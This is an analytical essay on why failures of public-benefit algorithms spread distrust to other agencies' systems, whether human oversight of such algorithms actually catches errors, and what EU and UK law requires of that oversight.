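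However, people can become less averse to an algorithm even when they have little power to correct it. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports an economic experiment that repeated earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues. Algorithm aversion fell significantly when participants could change the algorithm's results, and the earlier work had found this even when they could change them by only a few percent. An adjustment that small can't correct a large error. A nurse allowed to change Tammy Dobbs's 32 hours by 5%, for example, could have restored less than two of the 24 hours Dobbs had lost. Participants in these experiments adjusted results for their own use, though, while a claimant has to rely on someone else's adjustment.

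To test the correction explanation, researchers could tell people how long Ohio's reviewer spends on each file and whether she may overrule the algorithm. If people are counting on her to catch mistakes, the promise of oversight should reassure them much less when she has two minutes per file, and hardly at all when she can't change the figure. If they are responding to the mere presence of a person, these details should make little difference. The test wouldn't show whether real reviewers catch many errors, because the ratings depend only on what people expect of them.

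### Learning from a failure

An official in Ohio who reads about Michigan's mistakes can check whether her own office is making them, but Ohio's algorithm will keep working the same way until somebody changes it. Anyone who thinks this way has a reason to let Michigan's failure lower their trust in another algorithm but not in another official.

The closest evidence comes from *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the wider generalisation of AI errors in its four experiments to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Each experiment varied only one factor, so the researchers presumably measured this belief instead of changing it, which would leave the same doubt about cause and effect as in Study 2.

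Inflexibility and an inability to learn are also different faults. An official could make an exception for a claimant whose illness doesn't fit the form but handle the next such claimant no better, or could learn from such cases without ever making an exception. Only learning explains why a failure in Michigan should matter less once officials elsewhere have heard about it.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, varied whether an algorithm seemed to learn. They recall that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought algorithms better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but much worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that belief makes people avoid algorithms that err, showing them an algorithm that improves should reduce that avoidance.

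Berger and colleagues asked 452 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine managing a call centre and to forecast the number of calls on a given day. Participants had clues such as the date, recent sales and website traffic. They made eight practice forecasts and then a ninth that could earn them a bonus. Their advisor was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and the two gave identical forecasts.

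Some participants had the advisor's help only in the last round. Others also saw forecasts during practice from one of two versions of the advisor. One version's error stayed at around 5 or 6% throughout, while the other's fell from 12% in the first round to about 4.5% in the eighth. The two were about equally accurate by the end, but the improving version was slightly worse on average, so participants had no reason to prefer its overall record.

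In the ninth round, participants made a forecast, saw the advisor's and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (advisor's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first guesses 5,000 calls, sees an advisor's forecast of 6,000 and moves to 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%.

| What participants had seen of the advisor | Human expert | Software |
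|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Errors that did not shrink | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Errors that shrank | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Participants who had watched the software err without improving gave its advice little more than half the weight that participants new to it did. Those who had watched it improve relied on it about as much as on the human expert. Watching the human expert improve did not make participants rely on the expert more, perhaps because people already assume that experts learn.

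The size of this effect is very uncertain. Improvement helped the software 33 points more than it helped the human, but the standard error was 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 64. Berger and colleagues excluded 184 of the 636 people who finished, including anyone who spent less than 7 seconds or more than 99 seconds on an estimate.

A larger problem for the learning explanation is that these participants judged the same advisor they had watched. Someone in Ohio needs to know whether *Ohio's* system has learned anything from Michigan's failure, and an algorithm that gets steadily better at handling Ohio's claims may still contain Michigan's mistake. Many benefit formulas don't adjust themselves. The Arkansas formula could have started to count diabetes only if someone had noticed the omission and rewritten the code. In such a system, the people around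 the algorithm do the learning. An official who makes the final decision can notice that the algorithm keeps missing something and start allowing for it, which is how the learning explanation can account for Study 5.

The belief that algorithms can't learn may also be weakening as people get used to chatbots. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), about 10% of open-ended reactions to a chatbot's factual error expressed hope that it could learn. But that share is small, and hoping that a chatbot will learn is different from expecting a benefits formula to learn.

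A test could borrow Berger and colleagues' method. After reading about Michigan, some participants would learn that Ohio's algorithm, which no person supervises, has the same error rate as last year. Others would learn that it reached that rate by making fewer mistakes each year. Matching groups would read the same descriptions without the news from Michigan. The learning explanation predicts that the news will reduce trust less when the algorithm has been improving. If similarity matters instead, improvement should help only by making Ohio's algorithm seem unlike the others, which the existing questions about similarity could detect.

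### Someone who can listen

A claimant may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can make an exception, even if she thinks the formula is usually right. On this explanation, she values having some control over what happens to her, and she has nobody to persuade when a formula alone decides.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that confidence in how government performs can rise while a sense of control falls, or the reverse. They surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read about tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessments for bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did the work as they do now. In others, AI did routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added a paragraph on one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose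 its own expertise, that people might be unable to challenge AI decisions fully, or that nobody could easily see how the AI reached its decisions.

Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. The trust questions included whether people could rely on government to make "quick and good decisions". The same description also increased the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. Among people who also read that AI decisions might be hard to challenge, that feeling rose to 5.36 and trust fell below its level for officials. The paragraphs on dependence and opacity were about as damaging, so people were troubled by more than the difficulty of objecting. After reading about any of the three risks, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

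An agency could therefore convince people that its algorithm works well and still leave them feeling powerless. But Wuttke and colleagues did not vary human oversight, so their experiment can't show that putting a person in charge would restore the sense of control. They also asked about a broader kind of control than a hearing provides. Participants rated whether the country was losing control over important government decisions and whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected their lives, and someone with an attentive caseworker could still agree with both.

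Control is especially hard to use as an explanation for Study 5, because participants there rated how likely Ohio was to make wrong calculations. Wanting to be heard is not in itself a reason to expect fewer calculation errors. A hearing might bring out facts that the formula had missed, but then the explanation would be error correction rather than control. Participants may also have felt more warmly towards a system with a person in it and rated it better on whatever question they were asked.

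Control is better at explaining why people hold back from applying. Expecting errors explained only a small part of the extra reluctance in Studies 6a to 6c, and wanting someone to talk to could explain some of the rest. Horvath and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their respondents cared much more about whether applicants could appeal than about how much of the decision officials made, which suggests that people want a way to object more than they want an official to be in control.

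People who want correction would favour a different official from people who want control. Suppose one official checks the arithmetic in every file but never speaks to a claimant, while another hears any claimant who asks and can make exceptions, but does not check the arithmetic. If people want correction, the official who checks files should lower the expected-error rating more. If they want control, the official who hears claimants should make them more willing to apply, even if they expect just as many wrong calculations.

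### Somewhere for the blame to go

An algorithm can't resign, apologise sincerely, or explain itself to a judge. When an official makes the final decision, people know whom to hold responsible. This could reassure them before anything goes wrong, because an official who expects to take the blame has a reason to be careful. It could also limit the spread of distrust after a mistake, if people who are angry at the official are less angry at algorithms in general.

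People seem to blame the human when a person and an AI fail together. The four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) described a two-member team handling loans at a bank. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and it had made a mistake that neither member had clearly caused. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score gave more responsibility to the person they were asked to judge. In some versions that person was an employee they had read about, and in others they imagined being on the team themselves.

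| Study and mistake | Person judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, discrimination | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| 2, falsified financial information | An employee | 64.59 | 51.42 |
| 2, wrong file numbers | An employee | 64.96 | 53.83 |
| 3, loans that clients couldn't repay | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 |
| 4, discrimination | An employee | 64.10 | 55.08 |
| 4, discrimination | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 |

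(For the falsified information, a summary in the article gives 65.59 instead of 64.59, but the reported statistics fit the lower figure.)

The human's share of the blame was higher alongside an AI in every comparison, even when participants were blaming themselves. In Study 2, the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose what it does. In Study 2, this perceived lack of freedom accounted for 5.33 points of the 12.15-point average difference between the two kinds of team, or about 44%.

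These studies were not preregistered, and the slider makes the results harder to interpret. Because the two shares always add up to 100, a higher score for the human could mean that people blamed the human more or that they blamed the AI less. When both team members were people, participants had little to tell them apart and mostly stayed near the middle, but they had an obvious reason to move the slider when one member was an AI.

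The main limitation of these studies for the question of spreading distrust is that they measured blame, not how likely participants thought another bank's AI was to make the same mistake. Less blame doesn't always mean that people expect fewer errors. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi on brand scandals, in which people reacted less harshly when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. Yet Longoni and colleagues' own participants expected more errors from the next algorithm than from the next person. People can forgive a machine because it couldn't have acted differently, and expect another machine to repeat the mistake for the same reason.

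Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person is hurt and the technology is protected. The Arkansas nurses partly avoided this role by telling recipients that the computer had cut their hours. If the state had announced that a nurse made every final decision, more of the anger might have fallen on the nurses while the state kept using the same formula.

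If people assign blame according to freedom of choice, as Nyilasy and colleagues suggest, they should excuse a reviewer who can't overrule the algorithm once they learn that she had no choice. If she is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, they will blame her anyway, perhaps because nobody tells them how little she could do.

In Study 5, Michigan's failed algorithm had no supervisor to take the blame, so the promise about Ohio could only have worked by making people expect a more careful official. The other effect, in which people blame a person for one failure and so lose less trust in algorithms elsewhere, requires a person in the system that failed. If this effect exists, trust in Ohio's unsupervised algorithm should fall less when people hear that Michigan's algorithm failed while assisting a person than when they hear that it failed working alone. Trust in Ohio's officials might fall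 more.

### What the five explanations predict

A nurse with enough time and the power to change Dobbs's hours could correct the formula's mistakes, learn from them, listen to Dobbs and take responsibility for the decision. A good oversight arrangement might therefore reassure people in all these ways, and the description in Study 5 was too brief to distinguish between these explanations. The explanations make different predictions when the arrangement is defective or when the algorithm has some of the qualities that people usually look for in a person. The table shows these predictions for how people judge Ohio's system after a failure in Michigan.

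| Explanation | Ohio's reviewer cannot change the figure | Ohio's algorithm works alone but visibly learns | The system that failed in Michigan had a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see algorithms as all alike | Oversight still reassures, if people no longer class the system with other algorithms | Distrust still spreads, unless learning makes the algorithm seem different | Little distrust spreads, as after a person's failure |
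| Correction | Oversight stops reassuring | A reviewer would add less, because fewer mistakes remain to catch | Ohio's promise reassures less, because reviewers evidently miss mistakes |
| Learning | Oversight reassures only if the reviewer can get the algorithm changed | Distrust spreads less, even without a person | Distrust spreads less if people think Ohio's officials have learned from Michigan |
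| Control | Oversight reassures less, because the person who listens cannot act | Little changes, because claimants still have nobody to persuade | People expect more errors but still want a person to talk to |
| Responsibility | Oversight reassures only if people still hold the reviewer responsible | Little changes, because nobody answers for mistakes | Michigan's official takes the blame, and less distrust reaches other algorithms |

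## Whether the distrust and the reassurance are deserved

A woman in Kentucky who grows wary of her state's formula after reading about Tammy Dobbs may be mistaken, or she may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the little she knows. If she is then reassured to hear that an official makes the final decision, her trust is deserved only if that official catches the formula's errors.

### When a failure elsewhere is evidence

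Longoni and colleagues think that people generalise too far, and they use the word "overgeneralize" in their article's subtitle. They reason that agencies either hire various outside contractors or build their own systems, so the systems are unlikely to resemble each other. Elsewhere they are more cautious. They write that people think worse of other agencies' systems "perhaps unwarrantedly", and they leave it to future research whether seeing algorithms as all alike is an error.

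The experiments can't show whether the distrust is deserved, because they compare reactions to algorithms with reactions to people, and neither with the actual likelihood of another failure. If participants generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from an official's, they could be generalising too much from the algorithm or too little from the official. A rating from 1 to 7 also doesn't translate into a probability, so nobody can check whether half a point is the right amount of extra worry.

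A small calculation shows what the right amount depends on. Suppose that any benefit system has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault. Suppose also that two systems have a probability *c* of sharing the part where the fault arises, such as a piece of code, a questionnaire or a set of training data. If the first system turns out to be faulty, there is a probability *c* that the second has the same fault. Otherwise the two are unrelated, and the second is faulty with the usual probability *p*. So

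P(second faulty, given that the first is) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If *p* is 0.2, a reader who hasn't heard the news from Arkansas would put the chance of a fault in Kentucky's system at 20%. Once she hears it, she should raise that to 28% if *c* is 0.1 and to 68% if *c* is 0.6. She should ignore the news only if *c* is zero. Hiring different contractors makes *c* smaller, but two contractors can still license the same questionnaire or build on the same model.

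News that one system failed can be informative about another even if the two share nothing, because the reader doesn't know what share of systems are faulty. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 10% or 30% of benefit systems are faulty. A failure is three times as likely in the second case, so after hearing of one she should favour the higher figure by three to one. Her estimate of the chance that an unrelated system is faulty then rises from 20% to 25%. It should rise by less if she remembers that newspapers look for failures and seldom report on systems that work.

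Officials also share rules, training and managers, but one official's carelessness doesn't automatically carry over to another. If *c* were 0.1 for officials and 0.3 for algorithms, a failure should raise the estimate to 28% for another official and 44% for another algorithm. A rational reader would then show the pattern that Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference.

### How much different systems share

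Nobody seems to have measured how often two states' benefit formulas go wrong together. For two states that use interRAI questionnaires, *c* could be high for errors caused by a flaw in the questions and close to zero for errors caused by allotting too few hours.

Much better figures exist for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

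| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made the same errors more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

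If that last pattern holds for public services, better systems will fail less often, but each failure will give people more reason to suspect the others. For example, if *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while *c* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that the second system is faulty, given that the first is, rises from 44% to 62%.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of *c*. Random choice is also a crude comparison, since a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as machines. However, there is some evidence that models are more alike than people are. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's did.

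Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the simulation shows how one organisation after another could reject the same person because their models make similar judgments, which is what the reader in Kentucky fears.

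A newer study makes it possible to put a measured number in place of *c*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

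*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

When both rates equal *p*, dividing this by *p* gives the chance that the second model errs when the first does. The result is ρ + (1 − ρ)*p*, the same formula as before with ρ in place of *c*.

In one set of tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model errs 20% of the time (*p* = 0.2), an error by one would raise the other's chance of error to 49% within a family and 41% across families. Changing the supplier would help a little, but the risk would still be about double 20%. Those correlations come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, but errors in the models' written answers were nearly as correlated overall (0.25, compared with 0.28 for the classifiers).

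Pairing models from different families hardly reduced shared errors. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with a different kind of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

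All these results come from test questions, and the Arkansas formula was not a language model. Longoni and colleagues' point about contractors is somewhat persuasive for formulas of that kind, but much less so when agencies buy from different contractors who build on commercial language models.

### Failures on tasks that people find easy

People may still draw the wrong conclusion from an AI's failure, especially when the failure looks stupid. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports Raux and Dreyfuss's finding that people think an AI is less accurate overall when it fails on an easy task than when it fails on a hard one. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes the same tendency with image recognition. People judge what an AI can see by what they can see themselves, so they underestimate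 the reliability of a detector that misses something obvious to them.

This reasoning works well for people, because someone who fails at easy tasks usually fails at hard ones too. It works less well for machines, because the tasks that are easy for a machine can differ from those that are easy for a person. In an invented example, one official in five is incompetent. Incompetent officials get an easy case wrong 30% of the time and competent ones 1% of the time, so an official who gets an easy case wrong is 88% likely to be incompetent. One algorithm in five is also unreliable, but unreliable algorithms get such a case wrong 10% of the time and reliable ones 5%. The same mistake then makes it only 33% likely that the algorithm is unreliable, so anyone who judges it as if it were an official will be far too harsh.

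People also expect an AI that is bad at one thing to be bad at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A reader who learns that a formula left out diabetes might conclude that it can't add up hours either, but software that omits a diagnosis can still add correctly.

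These are mistakes about the system that failed, but they can lead to mistakes about other systems. Someone who overestimates how unreliable Arkansas's formula is, and thinks Kentucky's is much the same, will overestimate the risk in Kentucky as well.

However, an easy failure can justify distrust of the organizations responsible for the software. Any nurse could have told Arkansas officials that diabetes affects how much care a person needs, so omitting it suggests that nobody had properly tested the software before the state used it on thousands of people. That is a reason to doubt the vendor and the department, and to ask whether Kentucky tested its own system any better.

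### What a reviewer has to catch

Suppose for simplicity that a faulty system gets this claimant's result wrong, and that a reviewer catches and corrects a share *k* of wrong results. The reviewer then cuts the risk to the claimant by that share, to

(1 − *k*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*]

The table gives the remaining risk for *p* = 0.2, after another agency's system has failed.

| Share of wrong results caught | Systems seldom share the faulty part (*c* = 0.1) | Systems often share it (*c* = 0.6) |
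|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 68% |
| Half | 14% | 34% |
| Nine in ten | 3% | 7% |

A reviewer who catches nine in ten wrong results makes even the riskier system safer than an unsupervised system was before the bad news. The participants who trusted an algorithm more when a person had the final say didn't know what share of wrong results that person would catch, so whether their reassurance was justified depends on how well real reviewers catch errors.

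### Whether reviewers defer to the algorithm

The usual worry is *automation bias*, which means accepting an automated recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. The term also covers missing a problem because the system gave no alert.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. He concludes that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect. Automation bias is central to his argument. Police officers in London, for instance, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining an algorithm's output to reviewers doesn't reliably help, and can make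 them trust bad recommendations more.

Green argues that oversight is difficult because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the algorithm's output and the data behind it, and weaker when the reviewer is, for example, a nurse who has just spent an hour in a claimant's home and has learned things that the formula leaves out.

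Two large experiments with people who make or could make such decisions had different results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) note that most evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and health care, where people are used to reliable machines. They asked Dutch participants to act as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Parents and other lay people sit on such boards in the Netherlands.

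For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. All read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed her went against the written evaluations.

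| Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score | Dismissed the teacher with the consultants' lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Roughly nine in ten participants or more overrode the low score. Whether the score came from an algorithm made no significant difference in the first two studies. In the third, the civil servants were less likely to follow a score from an algorithm than one from consultants (*p* = .006). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the studies.

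That doesn't mean that *k* was 0.9, because these participants had no way of knowing that the score was wrong. If it was 95% accurate, many of them may have been wrong to reject it. The conflict was also easy to see, since both pieces of information were side by side in a small table. A caseworker with a pile of files would have to search for the evidence against the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well.

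*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how teachers respond to a recommendation that is plainly wrong. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to either a colleague or an AI system. Teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

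| Proposed mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's proposal | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of a harsh marking error uncorrected when they thought an AI had made it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which they report as a 22% increase. Without the adjustment, the increase is about 14%. The small difference for lenient marks was not statistically significant.

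The proposed marks were three points off, so these averages give a rough estimate of *k*. Teachers removed about 54% of a harsh error attributed to a colleague and 47% of one attributed to an AI, so the AI label made a modest difference. It is more worrying that they left about half the error in place whoever had supposedly made it, on a task where they only had to count the correct answers. The averages combine teachers who corrected the mark fully with others who left it alone. No real student received the mark, and some teachers might take more care in class.

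A harsh mark is like Dobbs's cut in that both give a person less than she is due. If caseworkers behave like these teachers, an AI label would discourage correction most when an error hurts the claimant. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people tend to read strictness in an AI as competence. The data support this only in part. The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for most of the effect statistically, but teachers gave those ratings after choosing a mark. The article also reports that they thought human graders were more capable than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

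Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark, although some of these comparisons are uncertain. Doctors were no better than lay people at noticing an AI's classification errors in experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, according to the trade publication DHInsights.

The Dutch and Greek studies differ in several ways that might explain their results. The Dutch participants could compare the score with a personnel officer's opinion, while the Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers but no second recommendation. The Dutch participants had to choose between people, while the Greek teachers had to adjust a number, where a partial change is easy. Nearly half of the Greek teachers also used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, whereas the Dutch studies took place in 2020 and early 2021,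 before chatbots were common.

### Reviewers who make results worse

A reviewer can also change a correct result into a wrong one. Let *r* be the chance that the result is wrong before review, and *m* the share of correct results that the reviewer spoils. The chance of a wrong result after review is then

*r*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *r*)*m*

If *r* is 28%, a reviewer who corrects half the wrong results but overturns one in five of the correct ones leaves the risk at 28.4%. The claimant is no better off, although the reviewer has overruled the algorithm many times. A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't show that oversight is working.

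Green thinks this happens often in American courts. Judges regularly depart from algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, usually to detain people the algorithm would have released. A judge may have good reasons for that in a particular case. Green also says that judges often treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

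Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for a similar pattern, which they call *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their second study, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a typical Dutch one for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% of those who saw the Moroccan surname dismissed that teacher, compared with 8.6% of those who saw the Dutch surname.

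The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = .042), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It was smaller when the scores came from the algorithm (11.6% and 10.6%) than when they came from the consultants (12.9% and 6.2%), though this contrast could be due to chance. The finding suggests at most that replacing a consultant with an algorithm doesn't stop people from using advice selectively. In the third study, the civil servants did the opposite and dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often (5.0% versus 8.3%).

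The researchers connect that reversal to a scandal that had just brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications that seemed likely to be fraudulent, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials wrongly accused families, many of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Tax employees examined each flagged application by hand and could ask for more information, but the Dutch data protection authority found both the automated selection and their investigations discriminatory.

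Reviewers can also do harm by ignoring good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Information about the case that the AI lacked did help them. This suggests that a reviewer is most useful when she has information that the algorithm doesn't.

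### Reviewers who do catch errors

The best example of successful oversight comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An algorithm there estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the estimate when deciding which reports to investigate. Green, who is sceptical of oversight in general, acknowledges an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

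Catching an error takes noticing it and having the power to correct it. A nurse who notices 80% of wrong allotments but can get only 10% of those changed has a *k* of 0.08. The nurses in Arkansas could not change the hours, so however observant they were, *k* was zero before any appeal.

Distrust may make reviewers more alert. The Dutch civil servants judged an imaginary school algorithm that had nothing to do with childcare benefit, yet they followed its scores less often than the consultants'. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small and not significant (6.9% and 8.8%). This pattern looks like a spillover of distrust among reviewers, although the study had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Such distrust could be useful if it leads officials to examine results more closely, but if they just reject more of them,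 *m* will rise along with *k*.

A second AI would never get tired as a human reviewer does, but it could miss many of the first system's errors if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system wrongly accepts 5% of false claims and the second 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the second system will disagree with 90% of the first one's errors. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, that share falls to about 56% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the average for models from different families, and to about 43% if the correlation is 0.36. In this case, the similarity that makes it reasonable for distrust to spread between systems also makes one a less effective check on the other.

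### When the label misleads

If people believe that a reviewer catches a share *k*′ of wrong results, but she catches only *k*, they underestimate their risk by (*k*′ − *k*)*r*. If they expect her to catch half and she catches one in ten, they underestimate the risk by about 11 percentage points when *r* is 28%, and by about 27 when *r* is 68%. A promise of ineffective oversight therefore misleads people most when another agency's failure gives them the most reason to worry.

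Megalokonomou describes the standard reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Green objects that officials and lawmakers believe it too, so they approve systems they would otherwise have rejected, assuming that somebody will correct the mistakes. When such a system causes harm, the person who was supposed to check it takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

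Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom the police arrested because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said the technology had not failed, and the vendors also blamed the people who used it. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but with an error rate that high, reviewers who caught nine in ten of the wrong matches would still have let through almost ten for every hundred matches the system made. Green argues that when officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it.

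## What follows for oversight in public administration

An agency that promises human oversight has to decide who oversees the algorithm, how long they spend on each case and what they can change. Some of these choices are set by law, but the law often requires much less oversight than in Study 5, where a person made the final decision in every case.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. A benefits agency would normally rely on such a law, which must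 include safeguards, possibly a right to human intervention. A human may therefore review a case only when the claimant asks.

Token involvement by an official isn't enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating an automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and the logic behind them, but this duty doesn't apply if an official plays a real part.

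The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states announced their agreed position in October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position now goes into negotiations with the other EU institutions, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

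The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include systems that control access to essential services. Lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rule as it stood in July 2026. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it. The Act therefore requires that a person be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a person to decide every case. People must confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible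 exceptions for policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Agencies must also tell the people subject to the system that it is being used, even if it only assists with the decision. But the article doesn't require agencies to tell them how much of the decision an official makes.

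The AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. For example, a developer can warn reviewers about over-reliance but does not control how many files the agency expects them to finish each week.

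Britain has relaxed the rules on automated decisions in its version of the GDPR. Most of the new data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the regulator's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (ICO, 2026). Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach that relies on safeguards. An agency can now let a system make most decisions alone if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

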